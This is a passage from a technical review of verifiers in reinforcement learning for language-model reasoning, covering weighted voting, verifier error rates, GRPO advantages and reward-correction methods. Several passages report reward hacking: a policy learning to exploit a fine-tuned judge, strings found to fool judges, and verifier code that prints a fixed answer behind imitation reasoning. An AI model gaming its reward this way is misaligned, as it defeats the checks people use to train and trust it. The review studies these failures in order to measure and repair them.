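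The improvement carried over to benchmarks the model wasn't trained on. Liao and colleagues trained on each of the three benchmarks and evaluated on all three, and the weighted vote did better in all nine combinations. For example, a model trained on MATH-500 with the verifier scored 14.7% on AIME, compared with 10.8% for one trained without it.

They also measured how well voting works without any training. On AIME, a plain vote over 16 answers from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 19.2%, and a vote using the verifier scored 20.8%. The trained policy also scored 20.8% with a single answer, so training on AIME mainly let the policy match in one attempt what the untrained model could already achieve with a verified vote. On MATH-500, the trained policy scored 74.6%, clearly better than the verified vote's 65.5%.

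None of these runs tests whether a verifier prevents the collapse that He and colleagues found. AIME has 30 questions, a size at which majority-vote training is stable even without a verifier. MATH-500 is close in size to the 512-problem set on which He and colleagues' runs collapsed, but Liao and colleagues made only 10 passes through it, compared with about 37 in He and colleagues' runs.

### Which parts of the verifier matter

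Running the code accounts for about half of the largest gain. Trained with a plain majority vote, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.8% on AIME. It scored 18.3% when the verifier judged rollouts without running code, and 20.8% when the verifier ran code. With a 7-billion-parameter verifier, the scores rose to 20.0% without code and 21.7% with it.

Liao and colleagues then replaced the external verifier with the policy itself. The table shows the results on AIME.

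| Source of extra votes | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain vote) | 15.8 | 13.3 | 36.4 |
| Policy checks its own rollouts | 16.7 | 16.9 | 39.8 |
| External verifier | 20.8 | 17.1 | 40.0 |

They conclude that the gains come from verification itself and not from another model's mathematical knowledge. The results for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B support this, since these models kept about 95% of the gain when they verified their own answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, however, kept less than a fifth. The external verifier is much worse than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at solving AIME problems, so its advantage as a verifier for that model is probably that it writes better code.

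Where the code runs also matters. When Liao and colleagues let the policy run code inside its rollouts and took a majority vote on the results, performance got worse. They suggest that the vote then mixed programming mistakes with reasoning mistakes.

The exact vote weight matters less. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ω = 5 gave the best result, ω = 10 was similar, and ω = 2 was within 0.4 points. Performance dropped only with hard filtering, plausibly because the verifier rejected almost half of the correct rollouts.

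The verifier changed the winning answer on 5.4% of AIME questions, 10.8% of AMC questions and 12.9% of MATH-500 questions. These figures don't show how many of the changes were improvements. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) distinguishes rescues, which replace a wrong answer with the correct one, from regressions, which replace the correct answer with a wrong one. It finds that similar gains in accuracy can come with different numbers of regressions. A verifier can also replace one wrong answer with another.

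Many of the changes on MATH-500 seem not to have helped. A plain vote was wrong on about 26% of the questions, so if every change had been a rescue, the verifier would have corrected half of the wrong labels. But Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score rose by only 1.6 points. Some changes may have been regressions, and some rescues may have been on questions the policy would have learned anyway.

A verifier also requires extra computation. With 64 rollouts per question, the weighted vote used 61% more tokens than a plain vote. With 16 rollouts, the weighted vote used 60% fewer tokens than a plain vote with 64 rollouts and scored higher on AIME, at 20.0% compared with 15.8% for the plain vote.

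### Logic puzzles

The clearest benefit came on a task outside mathematics, Knights and Knaves puzzles. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the player works out who is which. Liao and colleagues used puzzles with two characters. In one, A says "B is a knave" and B says "A and I are different".

The verifier translates such statements into logical constraints, and Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, checks them. If "true" stands for a knight, the first statement means that A and B differ. The second means that B is true exactly when A and B differ. Since they differ, B is a knight and A is a knave.

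The untrained model solved 52.1% of the puzzles. Training with a plain vote lowered this to 48.6%, while training with the verifier raised it to 78.5%. The reported standard deviations are just over one point, so the 30-point difference between the two methods is unlikely to be due to chance.

Two features of the task may explain why the verifier helped so much. A puzzle with two characters has only four possible answers, so wrong answers can't scatter as they did on AIME, and a wrong majority answer is likely to have many votes. The solver also makes no logical mistakes if the translation is right, and two short statements should be easier to translate correctly than a competition problem. However, Liao and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of puzzle, and don't report the verifier's error rates on it.

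### When a 0.5B verifier lowered the scores

Liao and colleagues also tried their method with a much smaller policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and a verifier of the same size, Qwen-Coder-0.5B.

| | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.0 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| Plain vote | 0.4 | 12.0 | 34.6 |
| Weighted vote, 0.5B verifier | 0.0 | 10.8 | 32.0 |

Adding the verifier lowered the scores by 0.4, 1.2 and 2.6 points compared with a plain vote. The policy still scored 6.0 points higher than the untrained model on AMC and 24.1 points higher on MATH-500, where its gain was 90% of the gain from a plain vote.

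Liao and colleagues give examples of the verifier's two common failures, writing code that didn't run and copying answers. One question asked how many starting patterns on a grid would turn into a single filled square in the center. The verifier wrote code with several comments that imitated reasoning and concluded that the answer was 1. The code then printed 1 without computing anything.

In a geometry example, the verifier used an undefined variable and then filled the program with repetitive comments about squared side lengths. Other programs lacked import statements or did not mark the code block correctly.

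The evidence that this verifier harmed training is weak. It comes from one policy, and the scores have no error bars. In the main experiments, the trained models' scores had standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.8 points on AIME, 0.9 to 4.5 on AMC and 1.4 to 5.1 on MATH-500, so differences of this size could easily arise by chance. On AIME, the usual 16 attempts at 30 questions make 480 answers, so 0.4 points is two answers. All three differences are negative, but that would happen one time in eight if the verifier had no effect.

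From this result, Liao and colleagues conclude that a verifier needs some minimum ability. Elsewhere, they write that increasing the verifier from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the AIME score of a Qwen mathematics model from 20.8% to 21.7%. But the scores they give for the 0.5B verifier are almost identical to the main results with the 1.5B verifier. Either "0.5B" is a mistake, or the smaller verifier worked about as well for that model. If it did, size alone can't explain the failure.

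Copying alone can't explain it either, since a verifier that copied every answer would not change the vote. Liao and colleagues say that copying reinforces the unverified consensus, which the baseline also does.

If broken programs occurred at random among the copied answers, they made the vote noisier, but probably not enough to cause a large loss with ω = 5. In the main experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% on AIME with either 32 or 64 rollouts. But a weaker policy could be more sensitive, because a few votes can decide the winner when its answers are scattered.

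The mistakes may also have depended on the form of the answer. A whole number is easy to copy into a print statement, but a model that codes poorly is more likely to make an error with a fraction or an algebraic expression. If the correct answer were an expression and a common wrong answer were a whole number, the wrong answer would get most of the extra votes. This systematic error could make J negative on such questions even if the verifier never did any mathematics. Liao and colleagues did not test this, and they don't report how often the verifier copied an answer, crashed or computed a result.

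Researchers could separate the two explanations with a control experiment that shuffles the verdicts among the rollouts for each question. This keeps the number of extra votes the same but removes any connection to the answers' content. If the scores stayed equally low over several training runs, random noise would be enough to explain them. If the scores recovered, the verifier must have favored the wrong answers.

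### Policies that learn to verify their own answers

Li and colleagues instead use one model to answer questions and check the answers, and training improves both skills. The model's checks determine the pseudo-label only if the most frequent answer has less than 40% of the votes. In that case, the model checks each of the five most frequent answers eight times by substituting it back into the problem. Among the answers that pass more than half of their checks, the one with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label. If none passes, the policy skips the question.

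The full method also rewards variety in the length of correct solutions on questions where the policy is confident. An experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base tests the two additions separately. Its baseline is a variant of majority-vote training that rewards the policy when at least one of several attempts gives the pseudo-label.

| Training method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
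| Vote without verifier | 11.6 | 8.5 | 75.6 | 47.1 | 36.1 |
| Vote with verifier | 13.7 | 13.5 | 76.9 | 45.4 | 35.3 |
| Vote with verifier and length reward | 20.1 | 18.2 | 81.6 | 53.7 | 38.1 |

In Li and colleagues' single-attempt results, the verifier raised three benchmark scores and lowered two, with an average gain of 1.2 points. This contradicts their statement that performance got worse on all benchmarks without it. Adding the length reward raised all five scores, by 5.4 points on average. The researchers did not test the length reward without the verifier, so the two effects may depend on each other.

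Li and colleagues' verifier also had to keep learning. When they stopped updating it, the policy's score on AIME 2025 was 9.8% instead of 18.2%, and the verifier's error rate rose above 35% as the policy changed. Liao and colleagues' external verifier stayed the same throughout training and still helped. However, it could rely on executed code, and the policy trained on far fewer questions, so the verifier had less change to handle.

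Lin and colleagues tested a third method, CoVerRL, which also trains the policy as a verifier. It did better than a plain vote in 9 of 12 comparisons. The average gain was 3.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.4 for Qwen3-4B. The three losses were all with the Qwen models and ranged from 1.0 to 1.9 points.

Small models can work as verifiers. Li and colleagues' full method improved single-attempt accuracy even for a 0.6B model, although results over 16 attempts were mixed for their smaller models. The ability to follow instructions may matter more than size. He and colleagues trained models on puzzles that involve combining given numbers to reach a target, and used the model's own verdicts as the reward instead of the vote. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved with only one of two verification prompts, while an instruction-tuned version of the same size improved with both. The 0.5B verifier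 also failed to follow instructions, printing a fixed value although its prompt explicitly told it not to.

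## Why verification adds little where the model is already right

When Liao and colleagues added a verifier to majority-vote training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 5.0 points on AIME 2024 but only 1.6 on MATH-500, which is much easier. They note that on easy tasks the rollouts already agree on the correct answer, so the verifier has little to change. When a policy is usually right, a larger share of the verifier's rejections are mistaken. If the verdict is the reward, these mistakes can lead training to reward some correct answers but not others.

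### How much room is left

A verifier can improve a pseudo-label chosen by vote only if the plain majority answer is wrong. Before training, a majority vote over 16 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was wrong on 35% of MATH-500 questions and about 81% of AIME 2024 questions. Even a perfect verifier could therefore have corrected no more than 35% of the MATH-500 labels, and this share shrinks as the model improves.

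The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's scores at each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels. The last column is the verifier's gain divided by the errors that remained after training with a plain vote.

| Level | Untrained | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Gain in points | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9 | 95.0 | 95.2 | +0.2 | 4% |
| 2 | 33.0 | 88.0 | 88.2 | +0.2 | 2% |
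| 3 | 36.3 | 85.0 | 87.3 | +2.3 | 15% |
| 4 | 32.5 | 69.7 | 72.0 | +2.3 | 8% |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3 | 47.0 | 49.0 | +2.0 | 4% |

At level 1, no verifier could have added more than 5 points. Liao and colleagues report that the benefit grows steadily with difficulty, from 0.2% to 4.3%, but they divide each gain by the plain-vote score, which is lower at the harder levels. In points, the gain is about the same from level 3 upward. Limited room for improvement also doesn't explain the result at level 2, where the verifier added only 0.2 of a possible 12 points. The levels average 100 problems each, so a gain of 2 points is about two problems, and the differences between levels could be due to chance.

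*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about a model that is right 99% of the time. Verification can raise its accuracy by at most one percentage point, and the remaining errors are probably subtle, so finding them takes a very good verifier. The paper therefore also measures relative gain, which is the improvement divided by the model's original distance from a perfect score.

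Measuring the share of remaining errors that the verifier removed also changes the comparison between Liao and colleagues' benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, that share was 5.9% on both AIME and MATH-500. For Llama-3.2-3B, it was 4.4% on both. For the other three policies, it was larger on MATH-500. The verifier was therefore no worse at removing errors on MATH-500, the easier benchmark, but there were fewer errors to remove.

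### What a rejection means

A verifier that accepts 90% of correct rollouts and 20% of incorrect ones has a J of 0.7, much higher than that of Liao and colleagues' verifier. If a policy is right 95% of the time, 950 of every 1,000 rollouts are correct, and this verifier rejects 95 of them, along with 40 of the 50 incorrect ones. So 95 of its 135 rejections, or 70%, are mistakes. If the policy is right only 20% of the time, the same verifier rejects 20 correct rollouts and 640 incorrect ones, so only 3% of its rejections are mistakes.

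| Correct rollouts | Correct among accepted | Gain from filtering, in points | Correct among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 53% | 33 | 3% |
| 50% | 82% | 32 | 11% |
| 80% | 95% | 15 | 33% |
| 95% | 99% | 4 | 70% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 | 93% |

The third column shows what Lu and colleagues call verifier gain, which is precision minus the model's accuracy. If a is the share of correct rollouts and q the share that the verifier accepts, then

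gain = J · a(1 − a) / q

The factor a(1 − a) is zero when the model is always right or always wrong. For this verifier, the gain peaks at 36 points, when 32% of the rollouts are correct. Lu and colleagues compared the formula with actual results for 144 pairs of models, in which one model kept generating solutions until the other accepted one. The more attempts they allowed, the better the formula predicted the improvement.

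The table assumes the same error rates for easy and hard questions, but a language model acting as verifier usually recognizes correct answers more reliably on easy ones. Gupta and Joshi quote figures from *Variation in Verification*, in which the verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If the policy is right 95% of the time, lowering the example's false negative rate from 10% to 0.6% reduces the share of rejections that are mistakes from 70% to one in eight. The 70% figure is more realistic for a rule that can't parse certain formats, because answers to easy questions can be in those formats too.

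The harm from mistaken rejections depends on how the verdict is used. In a filter, they only discard good examples. In a vote with ω = 5, an answer with more than five sixths of the votes wins regardless of the verdicts. If 95% of the rollouts are correct, the correct answer still wins even if the verifier rejects every correct rollout and accepts every incorrect one. The risk is greater when the verdict is the reward, because training discourages each rollout that the verifier rejects.

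### Eight correct rollouts

If all eight rollouts in a group are correct, a perfect verifier gives them the same reward, so every advantage is zero. A verifier that randomly rejects 10% of correct answers accepts all eight with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. In the other 57% of groups, it rejects at least one, and the policy gets a training signal even though every answer was correct.

| Correct rollouts rejected | Probability | Advantage of each rejected rollout | Advantage of each accepted rollout |
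|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | – | 0 |
| One | 38% | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| Two | 15% | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| Three | 3% | −1.29 | +0.77 |

When only one rollout in a group of eight is rejected, it gets an advantage of −2.65, whether its answer is wrong or the rejection is false. If the policy is right 99% of the time, only 8% of groups contain a real mistake, so most of the rejections it learns from are false.

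Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. In any group of eight with mixed rewards, the squared GRPO advantages sum to 8, so by this measure a group with one false rejection has as much weight as a group with four right and four wrong answers. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, gives the lone rejected rollout an advantage of −0.875 instead of −2.65.

False negatives also interfere with DAPO, which, as Gupta and Joshi describe, discards groups in which all rollouts have the same reward. With a perfect verifier, DAPO would discard every group of eight correct rollouts. If the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of correct rollouts, 57% of those groups stay in the training data.

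If the errors are random, each correct rollout is equally likely to be rejected. On average, any particular wording or method then gets −2.65 once for every seven times it gets +0.38, so the effects cancel. Apart from side effects of clipping, the false rejections make the updates noisier without pushing the policy in any direction. They also slow the correction of the last real mistakes, as the theory of random errors predicts.

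The effects don't cancel if the rejections depend on some property of the answer. Suppose one correct rollout in ten gives its result as a fraction, and the verifier rejects every fraction. The probabilities in the table stay the same, but the negative advantage always goes to the fractions, so the policy learns to avoid them. This can be harmless. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the policy dropped a formula marker and then learned the arithmetic almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

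A habit could do more damage if the verifier rejects a useful method, such as an unusual but valid line of reasoning that a judge fails to follow. On easy questions, the policy could switch to a standard method without losing accuracy. But it might then lack the unusual method on a harder question that requires it.

The policy learns such a habit only from groups in which some rollouts have the property and others don't. Verifier-weighted voting avoids the problem because eight rollouts with the same winning answer all earn a reward of 1, whatever verdicts the verifier gives them. False reward differences between correct rollouts therefore can't explain why Liao and colleagues gained so little at level 1.

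### More changed labels but a smaller gain

Liao and colleagues' verifier changed more labels on the easier benchmarks, yet Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less there.

| | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels changed by the verifier | 5.40% | 10.75% | 12.87% |
| Gain over a plain vote, in points | +5.0 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| Passes through the questions | 80 | 30 | 10 |

The limited room for improvement on MATH-500 explains why the gain there was small, but not why the verifier changed so many labels. The effect of those changes depends on how many replaced a wrong answer with the right one, how many replaced the right answer with a wrong one, and how many swapped one wrong answer for another.

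If the score rose by exactly as much as the share of correct labels, at least 5.0 of the 5.4 points of changed labels on AIME would have to be rescues. Under the same assumption, the changes on MATH-500 could be 7.2 points of rescues and 5.6 points of harmful regressions, or 1.6 points of rescues and 11.3 points of useless swaps between wrong answers.

The AIME figure seems implausibly good. Most majority answers on AIME were wrong, and wrong answers vary a lot, so some changes should have replaced one wrong answer with another. The gain may therefore have come partly from improvement on some questions carrying over to others. The number of passes may also matter, since a corrected label could affect training up to 80 times on AIME, compared with 10 times on MATH-500.

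Chance could also explain the result. The standard deviations between runs were 2.1 and 1.6 points for the two methods on AIME, and 3.8 and 3.2 points on MATH-500. If the runs are independent, the difference between the two gains has a standard deviation of about 5.6 points for single runs and 2.8 points for averages of four runs. The observed difference is 3.4 points, so the verifier may have helped about equally on both benchmarks.

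To explain the pattern, Liao and colleagues would need to report the number of rescues, regressions and swaps for each benchmark and difficulty level. They would also need to show when in training each change happened, how large a majority it overturned, and whether the policy later solved that question more often than in a run with a plain vote. All three benchmarks have answer keys, so saved training records would be enough to count the three kinds of change.

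Lin and colleagues tracked individual problems in this way during majority-vote training. The same breakdown for training with a verifier would show whether the verifier prevents the losses they found.

### Difficulty and model strength at test time

Other researchers have used verifiers to select a model's answers without training the model on them. Their results are easier to interpret because the verdicts don't change the model.

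*Variation in Verification* used 15 models both to write solutions and to check them. It sampled 64 solutions per problem and compared the accuracy of the accepted solutions with that of all solutions. On mathematics problems, the gain in accuracy fell to 10 points or less on the easiest and hardest problems, both with Qwen2.5-7B as the verifier and with the much stronger GPT-4o. Even the weaker verifier recognized most correct solutions to easy problems. On the hardest problems, models that were better at solving problems were barely better at checking solutions.

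Errors were also harder to detect when a stronger model wrote the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its J would be 0.17. The comparison used only problems on which every model had made at least one mistake, so differences in the problems don't explain the gap. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made basic calculation errors, whereas strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

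A stronger model therefore makes fewer mistakes, and the verifier misses a larger share of them. Filtering with GPT-4o as the verifier helped weak to medium models most. On one group of fairly easy problems, Gemma2-9B started 10.3 points behind Gemma2-27B, and filtering reduced the gap to 2.5 points. A policy in training might also make subtler mistakes as it improves, but this study compared different models rather than stages of one training run.

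Song and colleagues found the same pattern with other models. The gain from a fixed verifier shrank as the model writing the answers became more capable. They also had models with 7 to 72 billion parameters filter their own answers to grade-school word problems, retrained each model on the answers it kept, and repeated the process. After two or three rounds, filtering added almost nothing, regardless of the model's size. By then, the models' chance of finding a correct answer in many attempts had fallen. Song and colleagues suspect that they had settled on wrong answers to some questions, so the small gain does not necessarily mean that the models had become right about everything.

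A model can also gain little from verification when it has plenty of room to improve. Qwen2-72B answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, and filtering its answers with its own verdicts changed accuracy by less than one point. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a fact requires the same knowledge as recalling it. On small Sudoku puzzles, the same model solved only 8.8%, but filtering added 17.0 points, presumably because checking a finished grid is easier than filling one in. The 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing on the puzzles because it could neither solve nor check them reliably.

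Another reason some strong models gain little from checking their own answers, Lu and colleagues propose, is that these models already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check by the same model may then add little new information. Running code can add new information, which may be why Qwen3-4B still benefited from verifying its own rollouts in Liao and colleagues' experiments.

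### Whether to spend computation on solving or checking

A small gain may not be worth its cost. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared two ways of using a fixed amount of computation: generating more solutions for a majority vote, or generating fewer and having a language model check each one several times. If a check costs λ times as much as a solution, then S solutions with V checks each cost

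S · (1 + λV)

With the fine-tuned verifier, λ was 2, so generating a solution and checking it 32 times took 65 times as much computation as generating it alone. The verifier matched the vote with a quarter as many solutions. But with the checks included, it needed 8 times as much computation as the vote to reach the same accuracy on MATH, and 128 times as much to exceed the vote's best result by 3.8%.

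The benefit of verification depended on difficulty here too. On the hardest level of MATH, verification improved on the vote by up to 30% in relative terms, far more than on the easiest level. On AIME 2024, it almost doubled the vote's best score but used 256 times as much computation. A few votes are usually enough to settle the answer to an easy question. On hard questions the vote stops improving, but a verifier can still find a correct answer that only a few rollouts give.

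Liao and colleagues' savings with 16 rollouts are consistent with this result, because they checked each rollout only once, with a short program. They also did the checking during training, so it doesn't have to be repeated for each later question.

### Questions the policy never solves

At the other extreme, a verifier can't help directly with a question that the policy never solves. A perfect verifier rejects every rollout, which leaves nothing to learn from, and in a vote the correct answer has no votes for the verifier to multiply. Training can make existing solutions more common but can't create one that the policy has no chance of producing, a limit that Rad and colleagues call a support barrier.

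An imperfect verifier can make training worse when all eight rollouts in a group are wrong. If it accepts 20% of incorrect rollouts at random, it accepts at least one in 83% of these groups, and the policy gets a training signal even though there is no correct answer to reinforce. As with the eight correct rollouts, random errors cancel on average, but if the verifier always favors the same kind of wrong answer, the policy learns to give it.

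Whether a question counts as unsolvable depends partly on the number of samples. If the policy solves a question once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight rollouts has a 0.8% chance of containing a correct one, and a group of 64 has a 6% chance. Training on other questions can also make a question solvable. The verifier can reward correct rollouts once they appear.

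## Which repairs have been tested

Some repairs leave the verifier's errors in place and change how training uses its verdicts. Others improve the verdicts by adding a second check or using a better verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi, researchers have tested almost every repair against a single kind of error. Only seven studies in their survey tested a defense against triggerable false positives during training.

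### Correcting rewards for known error rates

If errors are random and someone has measured the TPR and FPR, training can use rewards that are right on average. Let a be the reward for an accepted rollout and b the reward for a rejected one. A correct rollout should earn 1 on average and an incorrect one 0:

TPR · a + (1 − TPR) · b = 1

FPR · a + (1 − FPR) · b = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives J · (a − b) = 1. The solution is

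a = (1 − FPR) / J

b = −FPR / J

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method, called backward correction, to recover the average update that training without noise would produce. *CleanRM* (2026) solves the same pair of equations to correct the training of reward models.

For the 80/30 verifier, which has a J of 0.5, accepted rollouts receive a reward of +1.4 and rejected ones −0.6. The average reward is then 0.8 · 1.4 − 0.2 · 0.6 = 1 for a correct rollout and 0.3 · 1.4 − 0.7 · 0.6 = 0 for an incorrect one.

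The two rewards are 1/J apart, so the gap between them grows as J shrinks. For Liao and colleagues' verifier, with a J of 0.28, they are +2.73 and −0.84. An incorrect rollout still earns 0 on average, but almost a quarter of the time it earns +2.73. At a J of 0.05 the rewards are 20 apart, and at 0 the equations have no solution. The variance grows with 1/J², so halving J quadruples the number of rollouts needed to average out the noise. When J is close to 0, a small measurement error can also give the estimate of J the wrong sign, and the correction then reverses the direction of training.

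Cai and colleagues' forward correction needs only the false negative rate (FNR). It weights accepted rollouts by FNR and rejected ones by FNR − 1, so that the average update points in the same direction as in noise-free training. With the 80/30 verifier, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8, so correct rollouts average 0 and incorrect ones average −0.5, which is −J. As J approaches 0, this signal fades instead of becoming unstable. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the forward correction learned faster than the backward one and tolerated more noise.

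During training, a small language model rechecks some of the answers that a rule rejected (about 10% of them, according to Gupta and Joshi) to estimate the false negative rate, the share of correct answers that the rule rejects. When the rule rejected correct answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule alone.

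### Why GRPO needs a different correction

The backward correction has no effect if GRPO normalizes the rewards afterward. For example, changing rewards of 1 and 0 to +1.4 and −0.6 only scales and shifts them, and GRPO undoes both changes when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards. To get it, they subtract the variance caused by random errors from the variance of the corrected rewards. For the 80/30 verifier and a question that three quarters of rollouts get wrong, this leaves 0.98 − 0.79 = 0.19, the variance under a perfect verifier. The gap between the average advantages of correct and incorrect rollouts rises back from 1.01 to 2.31. The variance estimate can be negative in a small group, so they set a minimum.

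The backward correction was also used with Dr. GRPO, which omits the division that would cancel it. The table shows accuracy on grade-school word problems after training with artificial random errors in the rewards.

| FPR | FNR | J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected → corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 74.3 | 65.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4 → 71.2 | 59.8 → 71.0 |
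| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9 → 70.6 | 53.0 → 68.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2 → 68.3 | 50.2 → 54.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4 → 56.3 | 35.0 → 38.5 |

The correction helped in every row, but in two of them Llama did better with corrected noisy rewards than with perfect ones, which removing noise can't explain. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. A simpler possibility is that in Dr. GRPO the correction just divides every advantage by J, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate and a weaker KL penalty. Egashira and colleagues similarly say that Cai and colleagues' correction effectively changes the learning rate. Training on perfect rewards with the higher learning rate and weaker KL penalty would show how much of the gain comes from those settings alone.

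With real reward models, the correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points on the word problems and 0.1 to 1.5 points on programming. Measuring the error rates for the word problems took 1,494 labeled examples.

One of the GRPO comparisons suggests that chance differences between runs are large. El Mansouri and colleagues corrected the rewards but kept the ordinary standard deviation, which by their own theory leaves every advantage unchanged. With one reward model, the score still fell from 76.5% without correction to 72.8%. They interpret the drop as evidence that the full correction is necessary, but if the two versions are equivalent, the drop must come from chance or an implementation detail. The full correction reached 79.1%, and its 2.6-point gain over the uncorrected run is smaller than the unexplained 3.7-point drop.

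### Where gradient corrections fail

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on an answer key in which half of the entries were the model's own mistakes, and gave it the true error rates. Neither the correction nor four other modified algorithms, including DAPO and Dr. GRPO, consistently improved on plain GRPO. All five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below training with a correct key.

The result was similar for human errors in database queries. Models trained on the original labels with the forward correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on corrected labels. A 120-billion-parameter model did significantly worse with the forward correction than without it.

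A single pair of error rates describes the average question, but a wrong key entry makes J negative on its own question. If the policy tends to give the wrong answer in the key, a correction based on the average J still pushes it toward that answer, and the backward correction pushes harder than uncorrected training does. Zhu and Kang did not test the backward correction or El Mansouri and colleagues' method, but both assume that one pair of error rates applies to every question. A working correction would require knowing which entries are wrong, and it would then be easier to fix the key. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked for wrong answer keys.

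### A second opinion on rejections

Rules for matching answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, so a second verifier can be useful even if it sees only the rejections. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a rule had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. (This differs from the false negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that are rejected.) The most common cause of these errors was ordinary language in the answer or the key. Early in one training run, the rule rejected all eight rollouts on about 50% of the questions, but only 35% of the questions had no correct rollout. On the remaining 15% or so, the policy produced a correct answer but got no training signal.

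TinyV is a model with 1.5 billion parameters that takes the question, the answer key and the rejected answer as input and outputs "True" or "False". Xu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 159,000 examples, half of them mistaken rejections. They then trained two policies on 5,000 questions, once with the rule alone and once with TinyV rechecking the answers the rule rejected.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rule → rule and TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule → rule and TinyV |
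|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 → 68.7 | 62.7 → 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 → 73.4 | 79.8 → 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 → 43.4 | 48.2 → 53.0 |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7 → 32.4 | 38.0 → 37.0 |
| Average | 51.8 → 54.5 | 57.2 → 60.0 |

Training took only 6% longer with TinyV, but most of the improvement is on HardVerify-Math, a test Xu and colleagues built from questions whose answers are hard for rules to check. Without that test, the average gain is 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They also chose training questions on which the rule was known to make mistakes, so the gain on an ordinary dataset would probably be smaller.

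Other second verifiers have produced gains of similar size. Huang and colleagues combined a rule with a language model, which added 2.3 points in one run but increased training time by 25.7%. Gupta and Joshi also cite a verifier that was far more accurate than Math-Verify on a fixed test but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

The main risk is new false positives. Rechecking rejections can only add acceptances, so both the TPR and the FPR can rise. If the second verifier accepts a share t of the correct answers that the rule rejected and a share f of the incorrect ones, J changes by

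FNR · t − (1 − FPR) · f

where the FNR and FPR are those of the rule. Take the rule and the language model whose errors Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500. If the language model made errors at the same rates on the rule's rejections, adding it would lower J from 0.90 to 0.65. Even a small f can matter when the policy is weak, because most of the rule's rejections are then correct.

Gupta and Joshi note that Xu and colleagues did not report TinyV's false positive rate. The TinyV runs showed no collapse, but when Huang and colleagues used a fine-tuned judge in the same role, the policy learned to exploit it.

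### Making false positives harder to exploit

A second verifier could instead recheck accepted answers, so that a rollout earns a reward only if both verifiers accept it. Budianu and Bejar explain in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown* that false positives matter most on hard questions because their training method gives rare successes the largest weight. A single wrongly accepted answer can therefore get the maximum weight.

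If an answer had to pass two independent verifiers, each with the 80/30 rates, the FPR would fall from 0.3 to 0.09, but the TPR would also fall, from 0.8 to 0.64, so J would rise only from 0.5 to 0.55. If both verifiers accept the same bad answers, the FPR doesn't fall at all.

Another approach is to retrain a judge on the answers that fool it. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers searched for words and symbols that a judge wrongly accepted, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and on two datasets the retrained judges prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. But a new search found other strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, so a stronger policy or a longer run might find them too.

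### Alternating with a perfect verifier

Some tasks have a reliable check that takes too many resources to use at every step. Egashira and colleagues tested using such a check occasionally on their arithmetic task, by replacing the flawed verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals.

Using a perfect verifier on every tenth step meant that errors that had caused a plateau only delayed training. The same schedule only slightly slowed the collapse caused by another error, but using the perfect verifier on every second step prevented it.

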